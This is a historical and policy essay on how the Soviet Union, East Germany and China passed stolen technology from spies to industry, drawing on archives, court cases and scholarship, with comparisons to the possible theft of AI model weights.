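Eleven days after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin reorganized the project by signing an order that created a Special Committee of nine men to supervise all work on atomic energy, from uranium mines to the bomb. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) gives the full text in English.

Beria chaired the committee. Georgy Malenkov, who ran the Communist Party apparatus, and Nikolai Voznesensky, the head of state planning, could get the party and the economy to cooperate. Pervukhin and Boris Vannikov, the wartime munitions minister, knew how to run industries. Avraamy Zavenyagin and Vasily Makhnev came from the NKVD. Only two members, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, were physicists. Scientists held eight of the eleven seats on the Technical Council beneath the committee, but the council only examined plans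 before the committee considered them.

The edict set up the First Chief Directorate under the committee, with Vannikov as its head, to manage the laboratories, design bureaus and factories directly. The directorate was in effect a new ministry, and it took over facilities from other agencies. Shamberg lists a munitions plant, Laboratory No. 2 and, from the NKVD itself, a uranium mining complex and a research institute. In April 1946, the government added a design bureau under Khariton in Sarov, a town it then removed from maps.

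Point 11 barred outside organizations from interfering in the directorate's work or demanding information about it without special permission. Point 13 put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on uranium and atomic bombs, whichever service collected it. This probably mattered more to the GRU, the army's intelligence service, than to the NKGB, the security service that by then shared foreign espionage with it. Vsevolod Merkulov, who ran the NKGB, had been Beria's deputy for years, but the GRU's atomic work now came under the head of a rival service.

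The list of recipients at the end of the edict shows how strictly Stalin's government restricted information, even among senior officials. Most received only the points that concerned their own work.

| Recipients | Points they received | What these covered |
|---|---|---|
| Beria, Molotov, Malenkov, Voznesensky, Mikoyan | All | The whole edict |
| Merkulov (NKGB), Kuznetsov (military intelligence) | 13 | Beria's control of atomic intelligence |
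| Pervukhin | 1, 10 | Members of the committee, heads of the directorate |
| Borisov (state planning) | 8, 10 | Planning for the project, heads of the directorate |
| Zverev, Golev | 9 | Money |
| Meshik, Abakumov, Antropov, Kasatkin | 10 | Heads of the directorate |
| Chadaev | 4, 9, 10, 11 | The directorate's creation, money, heads and independence |

The two intelligence chiefs learned from their copies that Beria would supervise their atomic work, but not who else sat on his committee or which factories would use what they collected. Pervukhin, who had decided which scientists could see stolen documents, did not receive the point about intelligence. Kurchatov, Kapitsa and Vannikov aren't on the list. They must have learned of their appointments some other way, so the list is a guide to who had the paper rather than to everything each man knew.

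### Department S and the questions for Niels Bohr

On September 28, 1945, the Special Committee created an office to handle the stolen material. Shamberg calls it Bureau No. 2 and says it translated and processed incoming documents, studied foreign nuclear projects and reported directly to Beria. The NKVD general Sudoplatov headed it, and one of his deputies was Naum Eitingon, who had organized the murder of Leon Trotsky.

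Sudoplatov also headed what other sources call Department S. Physics Today places it in the atomic committee, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lavrentiy P. Beria* places it inside the NKVD. Beria controlled both, which may explain the disagreement. In either case, intelligence officers ran the office, and they needed physicists to tell them what was worth finding out.

The approach to Niels Bohr in November 1945 shows how this worked. Bohr, a Danish physicist who had taken part in the American project, had just returned to Copenhagen. Beria's cover memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr (1945) explained that Beria had sent a small group to Denmark, supposedly to look for scientific equipment the Germans had taken. The group included an interpreter, a young physicist named Yakov Terletsky, and Colonel Lev Vasilevsky, another of Sudoplatov's deputies. Terletsky met Bohr twice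 and asked him questions that Kurchatov and other scientists had written in Moscow. Kurchatov then evaluated the answers.

Kurchatov therefore had some influence over what the intelligence services looked for, but Beria's people kept control of the operation and its results. Beria's memo names Sudoplatov as the official responsible for it. The typist recorded that the memo's three copies went to Stalin, the secretary of the NKVD and a numbered department, so Kurchatov was not on that list either.

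Sudoplatov's 1994 memoir, *Special Tasks*, implied that Bohr and several famous American physicists had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) replied that Bohr had not given Terletsky any classified information. The Los Angeles Times (1994) found other mistakes, including the claim that the physicist Leo Szilard had worked at Los Alamos. Sudoplatov's co-authors defended the book as oral history that readers should not necessarily take as fact. The records from 1945 are a safer source, and they are enough to establish what his office did.

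### How Kurchatov hid the source

Kurchatov had to direct research using papers that most of his colleagues couldn't know about. Holloway found that he did this by suggesting ideas and promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, according to the Carnegie Corporation. The physicists then investigated these themselves.

Those who did see stolen documents didn't learn who had supplied them. Khariton had sketches of the American bomb on his desk in the summer of 1945. At 89, he said in an interview with Higgins, *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that nobody had ever told him where the information came from. He first heard of Fuchs in 1950, when the British arrested the spy. After Fuchs's trial, the Soviet news agency announced that the government had never heard of him.

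Shamberg reports that only Kurchatov, Khariton and a few others knew that the first Soviet bomb followed an American design. The other scientists and engineers received general instructions and worked out for themselves why each part should be as it was. Most learned of the American design in the 1990s. The secrecy was mainly meant to protect the spies, but it also made the scientists' calculations a useful check on the stolen documents. Someone who doesn't know the American answer can't copy it, so if his calculation agrees with the stolen document, that is evidence the document is right.

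### Why Beria wanted a copy

Beria needed such evidence because he feared that the spies had been fooled by their sources and that the scientists might be disloyal or incompetent. He kept the scientists under constant surveillance, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he was particularly suspicious of Kurchatov. Khariton and his colleague Yuri Smirnov repeated a story from project veterans that Beria had a list of honors for everyone if the test succeeded and a matching list of punishments if it failed. In that story, the leading scientists would either become Heroes of Socialist Labor or be shot. Khariton told Higgins that he and his colleagues suspected that a second team, hidden from them, would replace them if they failed, but he never found out whether it existed.

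Kurchatov also worried that the documents had been faked to mislead Soviet science, and the physicists checked them thoroughly. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," Khariton told Higgins. The sketches came without all the calculations behind them, so his team redid the calculations from scratch.

Copying the American design suited Beria because he could check the physicists' results and the stolen documents against each other. With an original Soviet design, he would have had to trust the scientists alone. Shamberg argues that Stalin and his aides did not believe their scientists could produce an original design and wanted them to use the American one.

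The scientists disagreed about whether to copy the American work. Khariton's group already had its own design and was reluctant to drop it. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that repeating everything the Americans had done would be slow and expensive. He complained that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but couldn't read the score, and suggested attaching scientists to senior officials to make sure the officials' decisions made sense. Stalin let Kapitsa leave the committee in December, and Kapitsa lost his institute the following August.

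Besides distrust, there were practical reasons to copy the American bomb. Khariton supported the decision, and almost fifty years later he still called any other choice inadmissible, because the American bomb had worked and the Soviet Union was in a hurry. He also said that the second Soviet bomb, tested two years after the first, was an original design that was much smaller and twice as powerful. If so, Kapitsa was right that Soviet physicists could do better than the Americans, although they did so only after testing the copy.

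### How much time did espionage save?

Estimates of how much time intelligence saved the Soviet bomb project range from one year to three. Holloway thinks that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it, a saving of two or three years. Khariton gave Higgins the same figure. Kovalchuk and colleagues say about a year, and Shamberg found that figure in several Russian publications. The project took four years from Hiroshima to the first test, so by these estimates it would have taken five to seven without intelligence.

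Most people who have given an opinion on how much the spying helped had a reputation to defend. After the Soviet Union collapsed, some retired intelligence officers claimed that they, not the physicists, were the true fathers of the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Russia's foreign intelligence service also gave the physicists most of the credit, according to *Ex KGB* in The Moscow Times. Kovalchuk and his colleagues work at the institute that Kurchatov founded, so they have an obvious reason to prefer a low estimate of the time saved. Khariton had as much reason as anyone to play down the spies' help, so his estimate of two or three years deserves some weight, although he could only guess how long the project would have taken without them.

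Everyone who made these estimates agrees that the documents would have been of little use without the physicists. Soviet nuclear research was already strong before the war, and Kurchatov's colleagues could understand, test and use what the spies brought them.

### Who decided, and where the comparison fails

The intelligence services collected the secrets, Beria's apparatus kept the documents, and a scientific laboratory did the scientific work. The Special Committee, under Stalin, had authority over all of them and decided what the laboratory would get and what it would build. A government that stole an AI model might well divide the jobs the same way, with a committee near the top deciding which company or institute could use it.

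The Soviet division between stealing the secrets and using them worked partly because Beria ran both the secret police and the bomb project. Giving documents to Kurchatov helped Beria's own project and would have brought him much of the credit if it succeeded. A spy chief who expected another minister to get the credit would have less reason to share his best secrets. The bomb project also had Stalin's personal attention after August 1945. The people running later Soviet industrial espionage, which served many ministries at once, could not expect the same.

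The biggest difference from AI is that Beria could not have built a bomb with spies alone. He also needed physicists, mines, reactors and factories, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project. An intelligence service could run stolen weights by itself, and would need a laboratory or company only for something as ambitious as AI research.

A stolen model would also be much easier to check than a stolen bomb design. Khariton's team spent years verifying that the American design was genuine. A thief can run a model and see within hours how capable it is, although a hidden flaw or secret trigger phrase could take far longer to find.

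However, Kurchatov's way of hiding the source would not work well with weights. He could mention an idea in a seminar and leave the document in his safe. An engineer who loads a stolen model has access to all of it and would probably guess whose it was. The nearest equivalent would be for the custodian to run the model and pass on selected answers.

Stalin could also move any scientist or factory by decree. Today the strongest AI teams mostly work for companies. A government could force a company to help, but would find it harder than Stalin did to move a few hundred engineers to a closed town for years without anyone noticing.

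A stolen model would lose its value much faster than the atomic secrets did. What the London agent reported in 1941 was still true and useful in 1945, so Beria's doubts delayed the Soviet Union but did not make the information useless. If a spy service hesitated over a stolen model for as long as the NKVD took to find a scientist to read the reports, anyone might by then be able to download one just as good.

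## How did Soviet and East German spies pass stolen technology to industry?

By the 1970s, a permanent Soviet office took orders from the arms industry, found the money and told the spies what to bring back, so the Soviet Union no longer needed a special committee for each big theft. Most public knowledge of this system comes from a KGB officer who photographed its files for France, and from a 1985 American government report that probably drew on those files. East Germany had a smaller version, and enough of its files survived for two economists to estimate what the stolen technology was worth.

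### How an order worked

The Military-Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, coordinated Soviet weapons development. Its members included the ministers for aviation, electronics, shipbuilding, missiles and most other arms industries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes how the VPK turned these ministries' requests for technology into assignments for spies.

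Design bureaus sent in requests for the Western devices and documents they wanted. The VPK gathered requests from 12 industries and put the approved ones on a list. Each entry listed the ministry that wanted the item, a description, a priority, a spending limit and the services assigned to acquire it. The money came from a national fund of about half a billion rubles a year, which the Americans valued at $1.4 billion. The VPK divided the work among the KGB, the GRU (military intelligence), at least four other Soviet agencies and the East European spy services.

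The State Committee for Science and Technology processed the collected material and checked whether industry was using it. Each ministry reported what it had gained. The VPK used these reports to compile an annual account for the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, and sent copies to the collectors' headquarters.

In the early 1980s, for example, the electronics ministry asked for an American machine that tested memory chips. The VPK gave the job to the KGB and the Ministry of Foreign Trade, which got the machine. Soviet engineers copied ideas from it, which saved them several hundred man-years of work. Ministries could also make joint requests. Three asked together for a computer memory for cruise missiles, and the VPK put the request in its most urgent category.

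The KGB's technology spies belonged to Directorate T, which had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. The GRU had no separate scientific branch, but it expected all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect technology. For five of the arms ministries, including those for missiles and nuclear weapons, the GRU probably filled between two and ten times as many orders as the KGB. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributes this to the GRU's bolder methods, better cover jobs and clearer understanding of what to look for. As part of the army, the GRU may well have understood weapons designers better than the KGB, a secret police force, did.

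### What the arms industry got

The American report gives these figures for the late 1970s and early 1980s.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests issued each year, early 1980s | More than 3,500 |
| Share met each year, at least in part | About a third |
| Requests fully met, 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Hardware obtained, 1976–80 | More than 30,000 pieces, about half of them used |
| Documents obtained, 1976–80 | More than 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
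| Share of fully met requests that the spy services filled | 60 to 70 percent |
| Share of the most important finds that they supplied | About 90 percent |

The electronics and communications industries made about half of the requests that were met in 1976–80. Electronics alone received over 6,000 pieces of equipment. The aviation industry and the makers of tanks and optical systems saved the most money on research. In one of the most successful cases, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved Soviet designers about five years.

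The Soviet Union had a second program, which bought or smuggled production machinery in bulk. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran it with the intelligence services and often used private Western dealers. One dealer, a West German named Richard Mueller, had more than 75 firms at one time. The program brought in over 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics, and this machinery went directly into factories.

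These figures come from the Pentagon, which was arguing for tighter export controls, and a large, efficient Soviet program helped its case. Many of the numbers originated with Soviet managers, who, the report acknowledges, tended to inflate their savings to make themselves look important. The report still describes the totals as conservative.

A second American account, Weiss's *The Farewell Dossier*, gives a different success rate. Weiss writes that the KGB's technology spies met two-thirds to three-quarters of their requirements. The two figures may measure different things, because unmet requests stayed on the list and the spies might fill them in a later year. Both accounts describe the same procedure, but this is weak confirmation if they relied on the same stolen papers.

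### The leak of the shopping list

Gus Weiss, who worked for Reagan's National Security Council, read those papers soon after they reached Washington. They came from Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer who evaluated what Directorate T brought in for the KGB. Vetrov gave 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981.

Vetrov supplied the names of more than 200 officers and lists of what they had collected and what they still wanted. In January 1982, Weiss suggested to the head of the CIA that American intelligence supply some of the items the Soviets still wanted, altered so that they would look genuine but fail later. He writes that doctored computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and faulty turbines on a gas pipeline. This account needs some caution, because Weiss was describing the success of his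 own idea. He also thought the plan would work even if the KGB found out, because the Soviets would then distrust everything their spies had stolen.

Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources, and according to Weiss the KGB's technology spying in Europe collapsed. Centralized ordering had made it easy for the Soviet government to match thefts to customers, but it had also put the whole program in files that one disaffected colonel could photograph. A state that circulated an order for a particular AI model would run the same risk, and if the developer learned of the order, it could leave an altered copy for the thieves to find.

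### The Stasi and its customers

The records of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, show a similar system. Its Sector for Science and Technology was set up in 1971 on the KGB's model, according to Macrakis (2009) in *Science and the Stasi*. The Sector was part of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch and had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988, according to Glitz and Meyersson (2017) in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*. Three of its departments collected technology. One covered energy, biology and chemistry, another covered electronics, and the third covered machine building and embargoed goods. A fourth department evaluated what arrived and passed it to state enterprises and research institutes.

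Macrakis, in *Seduced by Secrets*, found that almost half of the Stasi's agents in the West were stealing scientific and technical secrets. One was Hans Rehder, a physicist at the West German electronics company Telefunken, who sold documents for 28 years without getting caught. For the first two years, he thought his buyers came from East Germany's Ministry for Machine Building, which he had already worked for as a consultant. The story was believable because an industrial ministry would want documents like his.

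The Stasi set up a branch office inside Carl Zeiss Jena, a maker of optical and electronic equipment, to supply the company directly. On November 27, 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss applied for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip, then among the most advanced in the world. In Macrakis's account, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, the application got a number that identified the company, the year in which it wanted the material (1987) and the request's place in the sequence. In May and June 1988, an agent code-named Zelter supplied information on manufacturing and a sample chip. Another, called Joker, obtained the chip technology that September. Robotron, the state computer maker, had also put in an order, and it received material too.

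### East Germany's microchips

Carl Zeiss wanted the chip for a national program, launched by East Germany's leaders, to build the country's own microelectronics industry. Western export controls kept them from buying much of what they needed. *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008) follows the program through the Stasi file of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of its best smugglers.

Ronneberger was both a spy and a customer, since he was a senior manager at the import-export company of the main microelectronics firm and secretly reported to the electronics section of the Stasi's economic desk. In 1985, he arranged for the Japanese company Toshiba to provide the equipment and know-how for making 256-kilobit memory chips, for 25 million West German marks. Two years later, when Toshiba was in trouble over illegal sales to the Soviet Union, it offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed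 the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger made copies of the design templates, then broke up the copies and bathed them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, so East Germany kept the originals.

East Germany still couldn't make the chips at a reasonable cost. Chip production needs extremely clean rooms, which proved hard to build, and shortages in the planned economy delayed everything else. The country put 14 billion marks into microelectronics. A single 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, and the government sold it to factories for 17 marks. Similar chips in Western Europe cost the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. East Germany began mass-producing 16-bit processors about seven and a half years after the United States introduced them.

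Ronneberger was also paying 30 to 80 percent more than the normal price for embargoed goods. Some of his purchases served mainly to make the program look better. In July 1985, he negotiated to buy some 50,000 simpler memory chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German maker's name on them. A colleague let slip during the talks that the deal was mainly meant to "save face before the Politburo". If managers were willing to pass off imported chips as East German, their reports of what they had gained from stolen designs also deserve some suspicion.

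### What was the stolen technology worth?

Zatlin concludes that spying did not help East Germany narrow the gap in chips. The published version of *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) covers all of industry and finds that spying did help.

The study uses a Stasi database that survived the fall of the regime by luck. The database records 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi evaluators had attached keywords to each piece, such as "optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 sectors of industry. About two-thirds of the items they could assign to a sector concerned computers and electronics.

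Glitz and Meyersson then compared each sector's total factor productivity (A), or how much it produces with a given amount of machines, buildings and workers, in the two Germanys. They measured the gap as ln(A_West / A_East) and tested whether it shrank more after a sector had received more stolen information, controlling for the initial gap and how much research each side did.

The Stasi may have concentrated on sectors that were about to improve anyway. To address this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only informants who had been active from the start, and again using the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. The estimated effect was somewhat larger both times. They also checked whether the stolen information predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, where it should have made no difference, and found no effect.

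Without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the published estimate. An industry at 40 percent of West German productivity, for instance, would have been at about 35 percent. Most of the benefit came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information, and the benefit was greatest in sectors that were already closer to West Germany's level.

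The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in 1989 was on average 189 percent higher than East German productivity, and the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without the spying. That is a difference of about 2 percent on the measure used in the 2020 version, where the estimate is roughly six times as large.

The study and Zatlin's account could both be right. In the study's 2017 version, West Germany's electronics sector was 416 percent more productive than East Germany's, and the gap would have been 562 percent without espionage. Stolen technology could therefore have helped a great deal and still left East German chips far too expensive.

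### Dependent and behind

Spying also seems to have displaced domestic research. Glitz and Meyersson found that more stolen information was associated with fewer East German patent applications. Copies of IBM computers couldn't be patented, so some of the drop may reflect what engineers were working on rather than how much research they did. In comments reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". Macrakis argues that each new batch of smuggled documents kept East Germany dependent on spying and weakened its drive to innovate, which was especially harmful in a field that moved as fast as computing.

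Soviet engineers copied an Intel processor so closely that they kept most of its part number. But by 1985, the Office of the Secretary of Defense expected copying to become much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections on each new chip and master the steps for making it. The Office judged that the Soviet Union had learned to produce adequate weapons but still relied on the West for new ideas. It blamed this reliance on poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy and too much secrecy.

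Estimates of how far the Soviet Union still lagged in microelectronics differ. The Pentagon thought smuggled machinery had helped cut the West's lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. According to Weiss, Gorbachev's former science adviser Roald Sagdeev later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The Pentagon had a motive to stress Soviet gains, but even its estimate left the Soviets several years behind.

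Stolen AI models could create the same dependence. A company that relied on them could stop training its own, and would then be in trouble when the developer improved its security and made further theft harder.

### Orders and lucky finds

Soviet and East German spies routinely handed over stolen technology because a customer was already waiting for it. For example, the order for one chip had Carl Zeiss's number on it before anyone stole the chip. Soviet spies also had little reason to keep what they took. A KGB officor had no use for a machine that tested memory chips, but if a ministry used it, his superiors could point to that in the annual report as evidence of their success. If a Chinese AI company asked for an American rival's weights, and the government sent hackers to get them, the company would very probably receive them.

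Hackers might also find the weights by chance, for example after breaking into a developer's network to read its email. Nobody would have ordered the weights, so no ministry would be expecting them and the spy service would have no obligation to tell anyone outside it. Nobody in Moscow had requested the first reports on the atomic bomb, and about a year passed before a physicist read them. The VPK's figures mostly count orders, so they can't show how often Soviet spies failed to pass on material that nobody had requested.

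A larger weakness of the comparison is that an intelligence service might want an AI model for its own work, so it could be the customer itself. Several customers could also order the same model, as Carl Zeiss and Robotron did with the one-megabit chip, and the service would then have to decide which of them got it.

Even a customer who received the file might have to hide it from the rest of the government. In 1984, a camper van carrying smuggled silicon for Ronneberger caught fire in Erfurt, and about 250,000 West German marks' worth of the silicon was destroyed. The State Planning Commission had money for such emergencies, but Zatlin notes that Ronneberger couldn't apply for it. He would have had to explain what was in the van, and the planners were not supposed to know that the Stasi was stealing technology for the economy.

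## Who received the technology in US prosecutions of Chinese espionage?

Historians can follow a stolen memory chip from a Stasi agent to Carl Zeiss because East Germany collapsed and left its files behind. China's files are still closed, so the nearest substitute is a series of American criminal cases in which the Justice Department described who stole a technology and sometimes who wanted it.

The table lists eleven of these cases and the recipients that prosecutors named or described. The MSS does much of its work through provincial and city branches, so it appears under several place names. An indictment is a grand jury's formal accusation. In cases without a trial, the defendants have generally stayed in China, out of reach of American courts.

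| Collector | Technology | Recipient named or described | Type of recipient | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 61398 | Reactor piping designs, solar production data, metal companies' emails | Three unnamed state-owned firms and other competitors | State-owned industry | Indictment in 2014, no trial |
| Xu Yanjun, Jiangsu MSS | GE's composite fan blades for jet engines | Engineers from state aviation firms and a Nanjing university | State-owned industry, university | 20-year sentence, clemency in 2024 |
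| Jiangsu MSS officers, hackers and two insiders | Airliner engine | Unnamed state aerospace firm working on a similar engine | State-owned industry | Indictment in 2018, no trial |
| Hainan MSS and a front company | Submersibles, chemicals, gene sequencing, contract bids | State-owned firms in general | State-owned industry | Indictment in 2021, no trial |
| Walter Liew and former DuPont staff | Titanium dioxide production | Pangang Group | State-owned firm | 15 years for Liew; case against Pangang dropped in 2026 |
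| An engineer at the American company AMSC | Wind turbine software | Sinovel | Turbine maker | Sinovel's conviction in 2018 |
| Engineers who left Micron for UMC | Memory chips | UMC and, allegedly, Fujian Jinhua | Taiwanese chipmaker, Chinese state-owned chipmaker | UMC's guilty plea in 2020; Jinhua's acquittal in 2024 |
| Su Bin and two Chinese military officers | C-17, F-22 and F-35 aircraft | Military intelligence, Qingan Group; aircraft makers as hoped-for buyers | Military, aviation companies | Guilty plea, 46 months in prison |
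| Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai | Data from US agencies, defense contractors and universities | Customers of Chinese data brokers | Unknown | Indictments made public in 2025, no trial |
| APT10 hackers and the Tianjin MSS | Aviation, satellite, chip and other technology | Nobody beyond the MSS | Intelligence service | Indictment in 2018, no trial |
| Xu Zewei, for the Shanghai MSS | COVID-19 research | Nobody beyond the MSS | Intelligence service | Arrest in 2025, extradition in 2026 |

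In four of the eleven cases (Unit 61398, both Jiangsu cases and Hainan), spies or soldiers apparently stole for state-owned industry. In three, insiders supplied a company directly: Sinovel, Pangang, and UMC with its partner Jinhua. In two (Su Bin's, and Yin and Zhou's), people sold to whoever would pay. In the last two (APT10 and Xu Zewei), the stolen material can be traced only as far as the MSS.

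The three insider cases are the only ones in which prosecutors traced the technology to something a recipient was building. In the other eight, they have not proved in court that any Chinese factory, laboratory or weapon used what the thieves took.

### Soldiers and spies working for state-owned industry

In May 2014, a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a PLA signals intelligence unit in Shanghai, for hacking a steelworkers' union and five companies in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. The U.S. Department of Justice (2014) described these as the first charges against a state actor for this kind of hacking.

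The timing of the thefts suggested who they were for. Westinghouse was building four reactors for a Chinese state-owned nuclear company when one of the officers stole its designs for pipes and pipe supports. Alcoa received its first malicious email about three weeks after it announced a partnership with a state-owned aluminum company. The union's emails about its strategy were stolen at about the time it was speaking out on trade disputes with China.

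*United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014), the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, describes what the data stolen from Westinghouse and SolarWorld would have enabled a competitor to do, such as build a similar reactor with much less research. It does not describe anyone handing the data over. The hackers took at least 1.4 gigabytes from Westinghouse, or roughly 700,000 pages of emails and attachments, and much of it concerned the company's negotiating strategy. The Chinese nuclear company was already getting some Westinghouse technology legally under its contract, so the emails may have been worth more to it than the stolen pipe designs.

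The strongest link between the unit and a customer was a contract under which a state-owned company involved in the steel disputes hired the unit for information technology services. From 2006 until at least 2009, the unit assigned one of the five officers to do programming for the company, which included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries. The charges don't establish that stolen emails went into the database, though it would have been an obvious place for them. A military unit that builds databases for a steel company could plausibly also run a stolen AI model for such a company, keeping the weights and selling access.

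More is known about Xu Yanjun, because he stood trial. He was a deputy division director in the Jiangsu branch of the MSS whose job was to get foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (2024), an opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, describes how he worked with Chinese engineers. He invited foreign experts to give paid talks in China. Before a visit, engineers with ties to state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics met Xu to discuss the technology they wanted. The engineers then met the visitor, and afterwards they assessed what they had learned and considered what to ask for next.

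According to the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint, *United States of America v. Xu Yanjun* (2018), Xu sent a GE engineer a list of questions about fan blades made of composite materials in early 2018 and called them "domestic requirements" that he knew of. The list was probably the closest thing in these cases to the orders that Soviet ministries placed with the KGB. The university belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and regularly works with China's two big state aircraft makers, so the questions could have come from any of several customers.

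Xu also had a more direct contact in industry. In November 2014, he sent a document about diesel turbochargers to someone believed to work with a Chinese maker of engine parts, and explained that "xxx" in the text stood for the MSS. The complaint doesn't make clear whether the document contained stolen technology or described what to steal. In either case, Xu was discussing the MSS's work with someone in industry, using only a crude code to disguise it.

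The GE engineer was already cooperating with the FBI when he received the list, and GE removed everything sensitive from the file directory he sent back. The trial judge therefore had to estimate the harm Xu had intended. He arrived at about $50 million by assuming that a rival Chinese engine would take 1 percent of GE's market for a single year, so the figure is not evidence that anyone built such an engine.

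Xu's branch also ran hackers. In *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over a five-year effort to steal the design of an airliner engine from a French manufacturer and its American suppliers. Two employees at the French company's office in Suzhou helped, one by infecting a computer and the other by warning the hackers when the police noticed. A Chinese state-owned aerospace company was developing a comparable engine at the time and was the obvious recipient, but the announcement doesn't name it or describe a delivery.

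The recipient is even less clear in the Hainan case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged* alleges that MSS officers in Hainan set up a front company for hackers and linguists, who stole technology useful to Chinese companies and information to help state-owned firms win foreign contracts, such as for high-speed railways. It also alleges that universities helped recruit the staff, and that one in Hainan helped with the front company's payroll, benefits and mailing address. A university could therefore help with a theft and also receive what was stolen, which would make it easier for a stolen model to end up in a research institute.

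### Insiders working for a company

Pangang Group, a state-owned company, wanted to make titanium dioxide, a white pigment, using a process that DuPont had mastered but Chinese companies had not. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, sets out the allegations. Chinese officials made the process a development priority in the early 1990s and enlisted Walter Liew, an engineer in California, who recruited DuPont employees. Between 1998 and 2011, Liew signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies, which allegedly used DuPont's secrets to design production lines.

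A jury convicted Liew in 2014, along with Robert Maegerle, a former DuPont engineer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, they had sold the secrets to state-owned companies, whose plans included a factory in Chongqing that would make 100,000 tons of the pigment. Pangang, the buyer, went on trial in July 2026. Six days later, the government dropped the case without explanation and cannot bring the same charges again, so no jury has decided whether Pangang was guilty.

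The Sinovel case is the best evidence that a Chinese company used stolen technology. Sinovel bought the electronics and control software for its wind turbines from AMSC, an American company. In 2011, it recruited an AMSC engineer in Austria, who copied the source code so that Sinovel could run its turbines without paying AMSC. Sinovel then put software made from that code into turbines in Massachusetts, where American investigators could access it. In January 2018, a federal jury in Wisconsin convicted the company.

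Prosecutors had less success with Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker that paid the Taiwanese company UMC to develop memory chips for it. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American rival, and they brought Micron's secrets with them. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, agreed to pay a $60 million fine and promised to help prosecute Jinhua, but a federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. The evidence that the stolen secrets were used therefore concerns UMC rather than Jinhua.

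Of the three Chinese companies that prosecutors charged as customers, only Sinovel was found guilty. None of the three could stop its case by arguing that it was part of the Chinese state. A federal appeals court rejected Pangang's attempts to do so in 2021 and 2025. In the 2025 ruling, the court held that state ownership and control were not enough to give a company immunity. Ritti (2026) suggests in *US espionage prosecution of China's Pangang Group collapses, but caselaw endures* that the Pangang case may be remembered mostly for these rulings.

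Under these rulings, a state-owned company with American customers or subsidiaries could end up in an American court if it ran a stolen model. An intelligence service would have a stronger claim to immunity and no American business to lose.

### Su Bin's search for a buyer

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation industry, worked with two military officers from 2008 to 2014. He told them which companies and people to target. One officer hacked the targets and sent Su lists of the files he could reach, and Su marked the ones worth stealing. Su picked 146 documents and folders from one list that was 1,467 pages long. He also translated some of what the officer stole and showed some of the C-17 files to experts in China, so he could tell the officer that nobody there had seen them before.

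The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors'* says only that the group sent reports to the "final beneficiaries". The prosecutors' later brief, *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), names 2PLA, the military intelligence department of the PLA's General Staff, and Qingan Group, an aviation company. Both names came from a report Su had edited about a secret American military program, which the brief calls Project A. According to the report, the stolen material would help China speed up its own version.

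Su and one of the officers hoped to sell the secrets of the C-17, a large American transport plane, to Chinese aircraft makers for "big money", according to emails in Nextgov's *Chinese man accused of nicking data on C-17 U.S. military cargo plane* (2014). Su found the information hard to sell. He called one company "too stingy" after it paid $5,000, Defense News (2016) reported. An American official estimated that seven of the stolen C-17 manuals had cost about $1.9 million to write, and the officer claimed to have 85,000 files. Suspicion fell on Xian Aircraft, which was building a similar plane, but the company in Su's email remains unidentified.

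The price was low because a buyer couldn't tell what the files were worth without reading them, and once he had read them he had less reason to pay. This would be less of a problem with stolen weights, because a broker could keep the file and let a buyer question the model for an afternoon. He could also sell the same file several times, though each sale would lower the price of the next and make discovery more likely.

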